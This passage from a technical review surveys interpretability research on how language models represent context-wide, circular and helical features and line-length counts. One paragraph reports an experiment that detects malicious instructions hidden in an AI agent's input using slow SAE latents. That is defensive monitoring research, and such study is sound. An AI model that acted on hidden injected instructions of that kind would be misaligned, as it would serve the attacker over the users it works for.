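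The other reading is that the pair acts as a register, a reusable storage place whose content depends on the context. One side would mean something like "the first of the two subjects under discussion", and the text would determine what that subject is. The activation could still be a sum of directions with coefficients, but a direction would no longer correspond to one property of the input. Researchers could not label such a latent by collecting examples from many documents, and a classifier trained on it in one document would fail in another. Counting directions would also undercount features, since one line could represent thousands of topics. Reusing a line this way saves directions, but the network must also store which subject is currently assigned to which side.

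The steering results fit both readings, although Sun and colleagues lean towards registers because the steered continuations bring up such specific ideas from the text. A sharper test would compare texts that cover the same two topics in opposite orders. If the sign of the direction depended on the order of the topics rather than their content, that would favour a register, while the opposite result would favour a fixed property.

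### Separating slow signals from fast ones

Standard SAEs are poorly suited to finding context-wide features because they process each token separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that using the usual SAE loss amounts to assuming that latents on different tokens are independent and that the number needed per token follows the same distribution everywhere in a text. Measurements on two language models contradict both assumptions. The intrinsic dimension of the activations, which estimates how many independent quantities vary, rose steadily through the text. The number of active features may therefore grow through a document, in which case a single value of k would be too high early on or too low later.

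They also found that the 500 preceding activations could explain up to 80% of the variance of the current one. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 500 random directions would already explain about 22%, but the rest indicates that much of an activation repeats earlier ones.

Temporal Feature Analysis splits each activation into a predictable part, which an attention layer computes from earlier activations, and a novel part, which a standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) encodes. On Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. When the activations were separated into slowly and quickly changing signals, the code for the predictable part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slow signal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 and were closer to the fast signal. In 50 synthetic stories, tokens from the same event had much more similar predictable codes than tokens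 from different events.

The predictable part made up about 80% of the length of the reconstruction but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance by itself, while the novel part explained about 65%. Some of that length may therefore be an offset that is nearly constant across documents and so carries no information about them. The predictable code is also dense, so it does not provide a list of context-wide features. Training worked worse in a deep layer of a Llama model, where the novel part dominated. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context that no longer helps predict the next token.

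Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, kept an ordinary sparse dictionary but added a term to the loss. They reserved 20% of the latents for high-level features, and the new term encourages these latents to have similar activations on adjacent tokens of one text and dissimilar activations across texts. On Gemma 2 2B, their SAE explained 75% of the variance, the same as a comparable SAE without the new term. Classifiers using a few of its latents were considerably better than those using ordinary SAE latents at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from.

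The classifiers' success is independent evidence, unlike the latents' smoothness, because training encouraged smoothness but never used subject labels. However, the results depend on which tokens are compared during training. In a smaller Pythia model, comparing each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour raised accuracy at identifying which question a token came from by 0.11 and lowered accuracy on parts of speech by 0.10. In a sequence spliced together from unrelated texts, some latents stayed active after their text had ended. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model itself was retaining the old context.

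Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation, because averaging cancels detail that varies from token to token. In an example they picked by hand to show the contrast with an ordinary SAE, a reply gave a wrong answer to a number puzzle. The turn-averaged SAE had a latent for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the ordinary SAE's most active latents concerned only digits and arithmetic. Because the average includes tokens the model had not yet read or written at the start of the turn, it summarizes the turn but does not describe what the model represents at any one token.

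These approaches decide in advance how to divide slow signals from fast ones. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, instead let the SAE learn a rate for each latent. Latent j has a new activation aⱼ(t) on token t and a running state:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

The decoder rebuilds the activation from the states. With λ = 0, the latent behaves like an ordinary one. At λ = 0.99, its state takes about 69 tokens to fall by half without new input, and at the maximum of 0.999 it takes about 690. Most latents learned short timescales, and a few learned long ones. When the subject changed within a spliced text, a classifier using the slowest latents identified the current subject nearly as well as one using latents that researchers had chosen using subject labels.

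For most analyses, Luo and colleagues defined slow latents as the slowest 1%, about 164 of 16,384. Slowness is continuous, so this cutoff does not show how many context-wide features the model has. Language models had more trouble explaining slow latents than fast ones from their most active tokens, scoring 0.79 for slow latents and 0.89 for fast ones on Gemma 2 2B.

Because the running state gives the SAE a memory, a latent may stay active after the model has stopped representing the feature. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier to detect malicious instructions hidden in an AI agent's input and applied it up to 350 tokens after the instruction. The instruction remained detectable from slow latents, while detection from fast latents fell towards chance. Gemma 2 2B processed the text as an outside monitor, and the result doesn't establish that it still represented the instruction at the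 later tokens. Luo and colleagues think that the SAE's decaying state and renewed activity in the model both contributed.

### Copying a property or storing it once

So far the worked example has assumed that a network copies every context-wide property onto every token. A transformer can instead store a property on one token, because attention lets later tokens read the vectors of earlier ones. A later token can fetch the property through an attention head whose query, a vector computed from the later token, matches the key of the token where the property is stored.

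Copying 20 properties to every token of a 1,000-token document takes 20,000 places, one for each property on each token. Storing each property once takes 20, plus one each time a token fetches a property. The fetched copy takes up a place in the later token's residual stream from that layer onwards, unless a subsequent layer removes it. The saving therefore depends on how many tokens need the property and how early a layer they need it in. Storing the document's language once would save little because it matters for nearly every prediction, but storing the name of a party to a contract once could save a great deal because only a few predictions depend on it.

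Two sets of findings fit a network that gathers context at a few tokens. Der and colleagues cite earlier findings that the vector at a full stop holds a summary of the preceding sentence beyond what other positions contain, and that information about a named entity collects at the last token of its name. Luo and colleagues found that slow latents newly activate more often than expected at punctuation marks and conjunctions, while fast latents do so at nouns.

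Other measurements by Luo and colleagues suggest that the signal is copied to later tokens along the same direction. After an ordinary SAE latent had been active, later activations remained aligned with its direction, and this alignment decayed more slowly in natural documents than in sequences of sentences from different documents. Adding a latent's past activation to the reconstruction of a later token, mostly with a positive weight, also reduced the error, but not when the past activations came from shuffled text. The signal faded at very different rates for different latents.

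A register would combine the two arrangements, with each token carrying only a marker of the current subject and the details staying on earlier tokens. The steering results are compatible with this, but Sun and colleagues did not trace where the details are stored.

### Temporal superposition

Recurrent networks cannot look back at earlier tokens. They pass a single state vector from one step to the next, so that vector must hold any information used later. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, call the resulting crowding *temporal superposition*. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat their input after a delay of τ steps. Shi and colleagues explain in their survey that, for m features, the state must distinguish m(τ + 1) combinations of feature and age, because a feature that arrived two steps ago is due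 at a different time from one that has just arrived. Five features and a delay of three steps give 20 combinations.

In a network with linear recurrence, a feature's direction changes as it ages, because each step multiplies the state by the same matrix. An input of the wrong age can then affect the output, and two stored inputs can add up to resemble a third. If inputs are rare and the output passes through a ReLU, the network can avoid most of this interference by keeping features that are not yet needed pointed away from the output direction, so that the ReLU sets their contribution to zero. The trained networks did approximately this, with directions that spiralled as the features aged.

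Even so, networks kept fewer features when they had to remember them for longer. In the solutions analysed, networks with a two-dimensional state kept five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and one with any longer delay. Only about 8% to 54% of the trained networks had the geometries in question, depending on the setting, and Shi and colleagues found no comparable study of a large language model with a recurrent state. Sharma and colleagues consider this pressure less of an issue in transformers. A transformer still uses capacity on every token where it keeps a copy of a context-wide property, but it can remember the property without keeping a copy on every token.

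## Multidimensional features: days, months and numbers

Dense and context-wide features fit the sparse one-dimensional model poorly because they are active so often, but each can still be a single number. The day of the week is sparse, but it does not fit on a line because Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends. A circle places each day next to the days before and after it.

### Reducible and irreducible features

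Anyone can stack unrelated scalar features into a vector, so the length of a vector does not show that a variable needs several dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a test. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a vector to every input on which it is active. They rotate this vector, shift it by a constant, and divide its coordinates into two groups, y and z. The feature is *reducible* if some rotation and shift meets at least one of these conditions:

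- y and z are statistically independent, so p(y, z) = p(y)p(z). The feature is then *separable*.
- One part of the distribution has z = 0 throughout, and the rest does not overlap with it. The feature is then a *mixture*.

Dog breeds are a mixture if each breed has its own axis. A token that names a poodle has a value on the poodle axis and zeros elsewhere, so the vector is only a list of sparse scalars that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are the example of a separable feature, on the idealised assumption that knowing one says nothing about the other. (Land covers the globe unevenly, so a town at 50° south is probably in South America.)

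A circle passes both tests for irreducibility. The coordinates of a point at a random angle on the unit circle are dependent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0, and if the first is 0, the second must be 1 or −1. Rotating the circle doesn't remove this dependence. The circle also isn't a mixture, because a straight line meets it in at most two points, which have zero probability.

Seven exact points on a circle are a harder case. A line through two of them holds 2/7 of the distribution, so a strict reading of the definition would make the weekdays a mixture. Real activations are also noisy and never satisfy either condition exactly. Engels and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no conditions with two indices:

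S = the minimum, over all rotations, of I(y; z)

M = the maximum, over all v and c, of P( |v · f + c| < ε√E[(v · f + c)²] ), with ε = 0.1

In the *separability index* S, I is mutual information, the number of bits that y provides about z. A low S means that some rotation makes the coordinates nearly independent. The *mixture index* M is the largest share of points that lie close to a single line (or, in more dimensions, a hyperplane), where "close" means within a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from it. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

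The weekday cluster in GPT-2 has an S of 0.95 bits and an M of 0.475. An artificial irreducible feature scored 2.68 bits and 0.18, and an artificial mixture scored 0.37 bits and 0.64. The weekdays fall between these two on both indices. Nearly half of their points fit into one band, compared with 29% for seven exact, equally common points. Engels and colleagues base their argument on a comparison with other clusters from the same network, most of which look more reducible.

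### Searching for multidimensional features

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search for such features. If an SAE covered a circle with only two latents, both would have to be active on almost every point. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so the SAE should instead learn many latents that point to different parts of the circle. Neighbouring latents then have similar directions, so clustering the dictionary by cosine similarity should group them together.

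They did this for GPT-2 and for Mistral 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from that cluster's latents alone and projected the result onto its principal components. In GPT-2 they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B they found circles for the days and the months. The circle usually appears in the second and third components. The first component measures how strongly the feature is present, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

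They then scored 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by (1 − M) × S, averaged over several planes. The day, month and year clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Since they had already picked out these clusters by eye, the ranking is more a check on the indices than a discovery. The ranking also depends on the formula, as the month cluster fell to 105th when they ranked clusters by the worse of their positions on the two indices.

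Engels and colleagues do not know why they found so few interpretable cases. They may have failed to recognise some high-scoring clusters, most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or few such features may exist. Three clear examples among 1,000 clusters are therefore weak evidence of how common such features are.

They also acknowledge that their definition describes only how activations are distributed, not what the network does with them. In an appendix they consider a definition based on interventions, but it works only for a chosen set of prompts, so it cannot guide an unsupervised search.

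### Patching the weekday circle

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Pairing seven days with seven durations gives 49 prompts, and pairing twelve months with twelve durations gives 144.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
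| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 cannot do the tasks even though it has the circles. The two larger models fail at the same arithmetic when it is written as plain modular addition, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

Engels and colleagues intervened on the token that names the starting day or month. They took the five largest principal components at a given layer and trained a linear probe to map them to the right position on a unit circle. They then moved the activation to the position of a different day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. If the model uses the circle to determine the day, its answer should change to match the new day.

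They compared the circle intervention with three others: patching in the whole layer from a prompt with the other day, patching only the five principal components, and replacing the whole layer with its average. In early layers, patching the circle had almost the same effect as patching the whole layer, and usually a larger effect than patching the five components. But patching the five components left the rest of the activation unchanged, so traces of the original day could still influence the answer, while the circle intervention averaged them away. This makes the circle's advantage over the five components less impressive than it looks. The effect of the circle intervention fades around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the final token.

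Intervening on the plane found by the SAE search also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, it shifted the logit difference between the old and new answers to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a probe trained on the task. At layer 6, the layer 8 probe had no useful effect (0.03), but the SAE plane still gave −2.32. This links the circle found by the search to the one that affects the model's answers.

Finally, they moved the activation to points off the circle, covering radii from 0 to 2 and 100 angles at each radius. The answers indicate that Mistral gets the day from the angle. But the same pattern would appear whether the model added durations by rotating around the circle or only identified the closest of seven directions and did the arithmetic elsewhere.

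### What "linear" means

An early version of the paper set off an argument over whether these features refute the *linear representation hypothesis*. The name covers both the claim that every feature lies along a single direction and the claim that activations are sums of features. Circular features contradict the first claim but are compatible with the second.

In an Anthropic note from July 2024, Chris Olah conceded that *Toy Models of Superposition* had conflated linearity with one-dimensionality, and that its promised appendix on multidimensional features never appeared. He proposed calling a representation linear if features combine by addition and a stronger feature is a longer vector in the same direction. A multidimensional feature can satisfy both conditions. Each point on the circle then defines a ray from the origin, along which the meaning stays fixed and only the intensity changes,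 as in the cones found in GPT-2.

Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and nonlinear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension. In the additive feature model, fᵢ becomes a short vector and the direction vᵢ becomes a d × b matrix Vᵢ. They still assume that features are sparse and that their subspaces are nearly perpendicular to each other, and they prove in an appendix that exponentially many such subspaces fit.

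One can probably describe any multidimensional feature as a collection of one-dimensional features that occur together. In the same note, Olah asked when the multidimensional description is better, a question that matters more than the wording. He suggested continuity as evidence for the multidimensional description. If a model represented midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, the circle would be more than a convenient arrangement of seven labels.

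### Numbers as helices

Numbers are stronger evidence for multidimensional features, because models use several circles at once. A *Fourier feature* with period T represents a number a by the pair (cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)), a position on a circle that repeats every T numbers as a increases. With T = 10 the position gives the last digit, and with T = 2 it gives parity. *Pre-Trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that low frequencies mainly help models approximate the size of a sum, while high frequencies help with exact properties such as whether the sum is even.

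Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation at a number's token as a linear map applied to

B(a) = [a, and cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

One circle plus the straight-line term a would trace a helix, so they call the whole shape a generalised helix. It has nine terms, but sin(πa) is zero for every whole number a, so the shape occupies eight dimensions.

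The periods complement each other. Suppose every circle has radius 1. On the circle with T = 100, the points for 16 and 17 are only 0.06 apart, so noise could easily blur them together. On the circles with T = 10, 5 and 2 they are 0.62, 1.18 and 2 apart, and over all four circles the distance is 2.4. The numbers 17 and 27 share a point on each of the circles with T = 10, 5 and 2, but they are 0.62 apart on the circle with T = 100.

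Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the fit by inserting it in place of the real activation and measuring how much the correct answer's logit rose. They compared it with inserting the whole activation, its first nine principal components, or a polynomial fit with the same number of terms. For GPT-J, the best layer gave these results:

| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
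|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix accounts well for addition and subtraction. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility does not explain the result. On the last three tasks the helix does worse than the principal components, and for division it is no better than a polynomial. The activations probably contain further structure that other tasks use.

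Adding numbers on a circle means adding their angles, and cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this way of adding the Clock algorithm, after earlier work on small transformers trained on modular addition. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the final token. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into logits.

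*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports consistent spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number representations of many language models, and attributes them to shared constraints from training data and tokenization.

### August as 8

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months by converting them to numbers. To find the month six months after August, it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. The model could instead have rotated around the month circle, much as models may add numbers by rotating around circles.

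They located the step by searching each layer for a small subspace whose contents they could swap between two prompts to change the answer predictably. Swapping the starting month or the number of months at the final token worked over 95% of the time just before the feed-forward part of layer 18. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and a subspace for the answer appeared. The same layer combined the inputs for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

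Feucht and colleagues did not find the month circle where this happens. Probes recovered the circle at the token that names the month, as Engels and colleagues had reported, but no reliable circle for the answer appeared at the final token until layers 22 to 25.

They then moved activations between ordinary sums and calendar questions. Inserting the layer 18 result of 6 + 8 into a month question made the model answer February, about as reliably as it answers such questions unaided. Inserting the result of "six months after August" into a sum made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. This worked in over 60% of cases, and the answer was never a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although their answers were the same month. Even for questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the insertion often produced the right sum (30 in this example),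 so the model can add correctly and then fail to convert the sum into a month.

In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, do most of the adding. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others in that layer reduced it only to 86%. The neurons fall into groups by period, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Removing the two parity neurons moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

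The steering is the weakest part of the study. Feucht and colleagues trained Fourier probes on ordinary sums and used them to change the model's answers to calendar questions, but this worked only after they made the circles ten times their natural size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a popular account of the work, therefore calls the explanation compelling but incomplete. The study also does not explain how the model converts 14 into February, and it tests only one model and only questions that require adding forwards.

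These results are compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, which acted on the month's own token before attention copied its content to the final token. Changing the position on the circle changes which day or month the later layers use, whether they rotate the circle or convert its seven or twelve positions into numbers. The interventions therefore support the claim that models read days and months from circles, but not the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, that description fits the circles for numbers better. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B might work differently, but nobody has shown that they rotate the month circle.

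The general case for multidimensional features still holds, because the number circles with periods 5, 10 and above are two-dimensional too. They also show a weakness in the statistical definition. For numbers from 0 to 99, the position on the circle with the longest period determines the positions on all the others. The circles are therefore far from independent, and the separability test would not divide them, even though the neurons that compute the sum process them separately.

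The shape of a feature also depends on the task. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, chose candidate shapes in advance, found the linear projection of the activations that best matched each one, and compared the errors on held-out data. For calendar dates, a circle fitted best when the models had to say who did something first, and separate clusters fitted best when they had to say who was born in a given season. Adding noise to the fitted subspaces impaired the models' reasoning, but adding the same noise to random subspaces hardly affected it.

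The number circles may not fully explain how models do month arithmetic. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to bring its circles for the starting month and the number of months closer to perfect circles, without training it on answers. Accuracy on questions with sums up to 96 rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, about the same as with training on the answers (71.9%). But copying only the improved circles into the original model gave 37.3%, while copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the gain. Training on the circles evidently improved something else that the model needs, possibly the conversion from sums to months.

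### Moving between the days

Another way to test whether the curve matters is to move activations through the spaces between the points on a circle. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for each answer in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved the activation from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line, and tracked the output probabilities. If the days formed a regular heptagon, a straight line between two days three steps apart would pass less than a quarter of the radius from the centre, where no day lies.

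Steering along the curve moved probability through the days in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Steering along straight lines made it jump between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes moved it to unrelated words. To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and calculated how far the outputs along each path were from it on average.

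| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The relation also held in reverse. A search for activations that would move the output smoothly from day to day produced a path that resembled the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays.

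The experiment shows that steering along the curve works better than steering along a line, but it intervened at layer 28, near the output, after the answer's circle has formed. It therefore doesn't directly test how the model does the arithmetic, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave controlling such intermediate variables to future work. They also knew the order of the values in advance, and in every language task the answers were the values on the curve. For abstract concepts such as flattery, the order isn't known in advance and the answers aren't values on the curve.

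Steering looks less smooth at an early layer. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activation at constant speed around the weekday circle at layer 2 of the same model. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. They also measured how strongly small changes at layer 2 affect layer 28. This sensitivity had a minimum at each of the seven days, and the minima extended inwards and outwards from the circle like spokes. They argue that steering at layer 28 looks smooth because changes there pass almost directly into the logits.

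Gupta and colleagues also tested Olah's criterion. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift a weekday's activation in Mistral towards the previous and the next day, which suggested a continuous representation of time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts with clock times, but they were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about weather or mood caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction outside the weekday plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but outside that plane.

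Prompts that were ambiguous between two days did not produce activations in the gap between those days either. As a prompt became more evenly balanced between Monday and Tuesday, the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke, then outwards along the other's once the prompt favoured the other day. In nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text, points for the same day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter disappeared when the researchers subtracted the shift that the preceding text caused in all seven days together.

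The evidence suggests that weekdays form seven separate states arranged in a circle rather than a continuous variable. The absence of anything between the days supports this more directly than the sensitivity measurements do. Those are less secure, because the logits for the weekday names account for much of the pattern and researchers do not yet fully understand what low sensitivity means. Gupta and colleagues point out that there are only seven weekdays to begin with, so a quantity that varies continuously could behave differently.

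## Position and running counts: variables that are both dense and curved

The weekday circle holds only seven values and matters on few tokens, whereas a model may have to tell hundreds of positions apart and every token has one. Position therefore breaks both assumptions of the sparse one-dimensional model. Researchers also have a fuller account of why a network would use a curve for position than for any other variable.

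### GPT-2's position helix

GPT-2 has a learned vector for each of the 1,024 positions a token can occupy in its input, and it adds that vector to the token's own vector before the first layer. In the smallest version, each vector has 768 components. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that three dimensions hold about 90% of the variance of the position vectors, which trace a helix through those dimensions in order of position. If one component counted from 0 to 1,023 and the others stayed fixed, the vectors would lie on a straight line instead.

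Yedidia examined nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford, and the helix was clear in all but OpenAI's largest. In OpenAI's models, the first 100 or so positions lie further apart than the rest and partly outside the main three dimensions. The token vectors lie mostly outside those dimensions, so position and meaning hardly interfere when the model adds the two vectors.

Yedidia did not explain why the positions form a helix, but readers of the post proposed a reason. An attention head that looks back a fixed number of tokens needs a single linear operation that shifts any position by that number. This is possible if the positions lie on a line, where the shift is a translation, or on a helix, where it is a rotation plus a translation. But a line with 1,024 well-separated points has to be very long. The normalization before each layer rescales vectors to a standard length,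 which would erase much of the difference between points on such a line. Curling the line into a helix keeps the points apart and close to the origin. Gibson (2025) found that the lengths of the position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, as this explanation predicts.

### Distance from a boundary in Gemma 2 2B

Newer models don't add position vectors to the residual stream, so their layers have to compute any position information it contains. In Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found dense latents that track the distance from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence.

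To find position latents, the researchers ran the model on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and projected the residual stream onto each dense latent's decoder direction. They computed the rank correlation, which measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another, between this projection and the number of tokens since the start of the text, the last newline or the last full stop. They called a latent a position latent if the correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4. Latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text occur at all depths. The paragraph latents did not respond to extra newlines that the researchers had inserted as formatting, so they seem to follow real paragraph breaks.

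It makes sense for such signals to be dense, because the distance is relevant at every token. For instance, a full stop becomes more likely as a sentence grows longer. But the search could only find latents that rise or fall steadily with distance. A latent that activates only around the fortieth token of a sentence would have a correlation near zero. A high correlation also doesn't show that the representation is a straight line, because a curve can rise steadily along one direction too.

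### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed study of a dense, curved variable concerns line breaks. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed maximum line width, and a model that continues such a text has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

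In one prompt, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the last one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51, so the model should predict a newline. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would bring the line to 46 and fit. The model's input consists only of tokens, which don't come with character counts. It has to add up the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, subtract, and compare the difference with the length of a word it has not yet written.

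Gurnee and colleagues tested Haiku on prose that they rewrapped at word boundaries, with maximum line widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. At every width, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

To check whether the count lies along a single direction, they first fit a linear probe to the residual stream after layer 1, which predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. This high R² doesn't establish that the points lie on a line. If the points for different counts were evenly spaced along a half circle, the best linear probe would have an R² of 96/π⁴, or about 0.986. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) contains a more general proof that a linear probe can recover a coordinate in time or space from a few slow waves. The unexplained 1.5% of the variance also matters. If counts were spread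 evenly from 1 to 150, it would correspond to a typical error of about five characters, or roughly a word.

The model represents the character count in several dimensions. Anthropic trained a dictionary of 10 million features on Haiku, and ten of those features each respond to a particular range of counts. At most counts, two of them are active at once. For example, one responds between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges widen as the count grows, so the model tracks long lines less precisely.

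Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the layer 2 residual stream over all tokens with the same count, producing 150 mean vectors. Six principal components explain 95% of the variance of these vectors. The vectors form something like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. The ten features alone reconstruct this curve closely, with slight kinks where it passes each feature's direction. Researchers disagree, here and in other cases, about whether to describe such a structure as a curve or as a set of features.

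### Removing and changing the count

Setting the components of the count subspace to zero at one early layer raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a newline. Gurnee and colleagues then edited the count in the prompt about aluminum. They subtracted the mean vector for 42 characters and added the mean vector for some other count c:

a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They did this on the last two tokens at three neighbouring early layers, and shifted the earlier token's count to match. Changing only the part of the activation inside the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a newline. This is good causal evidence, but it comes from a single prompt.

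Removing a subspace may also remove other features that overlap with it. Gurnee and colleagues say this is less of a concern for the count subspace, which is densely active and therefore "less amenable to being in superposition". A feature that overlaps with a dense one receives interference whenever the dense one is active.

The remark is an inference from theory, and it depends on the count being dense in ordinary text too. All the synthetic documents had lines of limited width, so the experiment doesn't rule out that Haiku tracks the count mainly in such documents. If it does, the count is a context-wide variable, and features that never occur in those documents could use the same six dimensions without interference.

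### How the model builds the count

Five attention heads in the first layer do much of the counting. Each one attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output amounts to an estimate of the character count, at about four characters per token, corrected for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The output of each head lies almost along a straight line, but the sum of the outputs is curved. The five heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads over two layers reach 0.97.

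To test this account, Gurnee and colleagues looked for text that would interfere with the heads. In the record of changes to a computer program, the characters "@@" mark a place where a line count might restart. Inserting them into the aluminum prompt shifted the heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. Of 180 two-character sequences, most lowered the newline's probability moderately from 0.79, and a few, mostly code delimiters, lowered it greatly. The sequences that shifted the most attention away from the newline tended to lower its probability the most.

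### Comparing two counts by rotation

The model also has to compare the current count with the line width, which it represents as a similar curve on the newline tokens. An attention head can do this by taking the dot product of the later token's query and the earlier token's key, each a linear function of its token's vector.

In a simplified version with one circle, the count c is the point (cos(2πc/T), sin(2πc/T)), and the width w is a point on the same circle. If the head rotates the count forward by ε characters, the dot product is

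cos(2π(w − c − ε)/T)

This is largest when ε characters remain, whatever the width. Gurnee and colleagues found *boundary heads* in Haiku whose weights line up the two curves in this way. These heads attend strongly to the last newline when the count is slightly below the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer did not line up the curves.

One boundary head isn't enough, because its output is similar whether 5 or 17 characters remain. Haiku uses about three per layer with different offsets. Each head's output varies most over a different range of characters remaining, and the sum of their outputs traces a curve in two dimensions that separates all the values.

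Finally, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. Late in the network, these two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real data, a classifier using this boundary in three dimensions predicted newlines with an AUC of 0.91.

### Why one dimension is too few and 150 are too many

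A head could not compare the character count with the line width if both were represented along a straight line. A linear map can only stretch or shift a straight line, so the dot product of a count c and a width w would essentially be c × w. A count of 55 on a 60-character line gives 3,300, and a count of 70 on a 100-character line gives 7,000, although the second line still has 30 characters left, so no single threshold could detect the end of a line at every width.

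A line also needs very long vectors. Suppose the model has to keep counts that are five characters apart, the typical error of Gurnee and colleagues' probes, at a distance of at least 1. The mean squared length of the vectors then depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement of 150 counts | Dimensions | Mean squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, centred on zero | 1 | 75 |
| One circle | 2 | 23 |
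| Three circles, with one, two and three turns | 6 | 5 |
| A separate axis for every count | 150 | 0.5 |

Since interference grows with squared length, a count represented along a line would disturb other features as much as 75 features of value 1 would. Normalization would also shrink everything else in the residual stream when the count's vector is long, and it would move points near each end of the line closer together.

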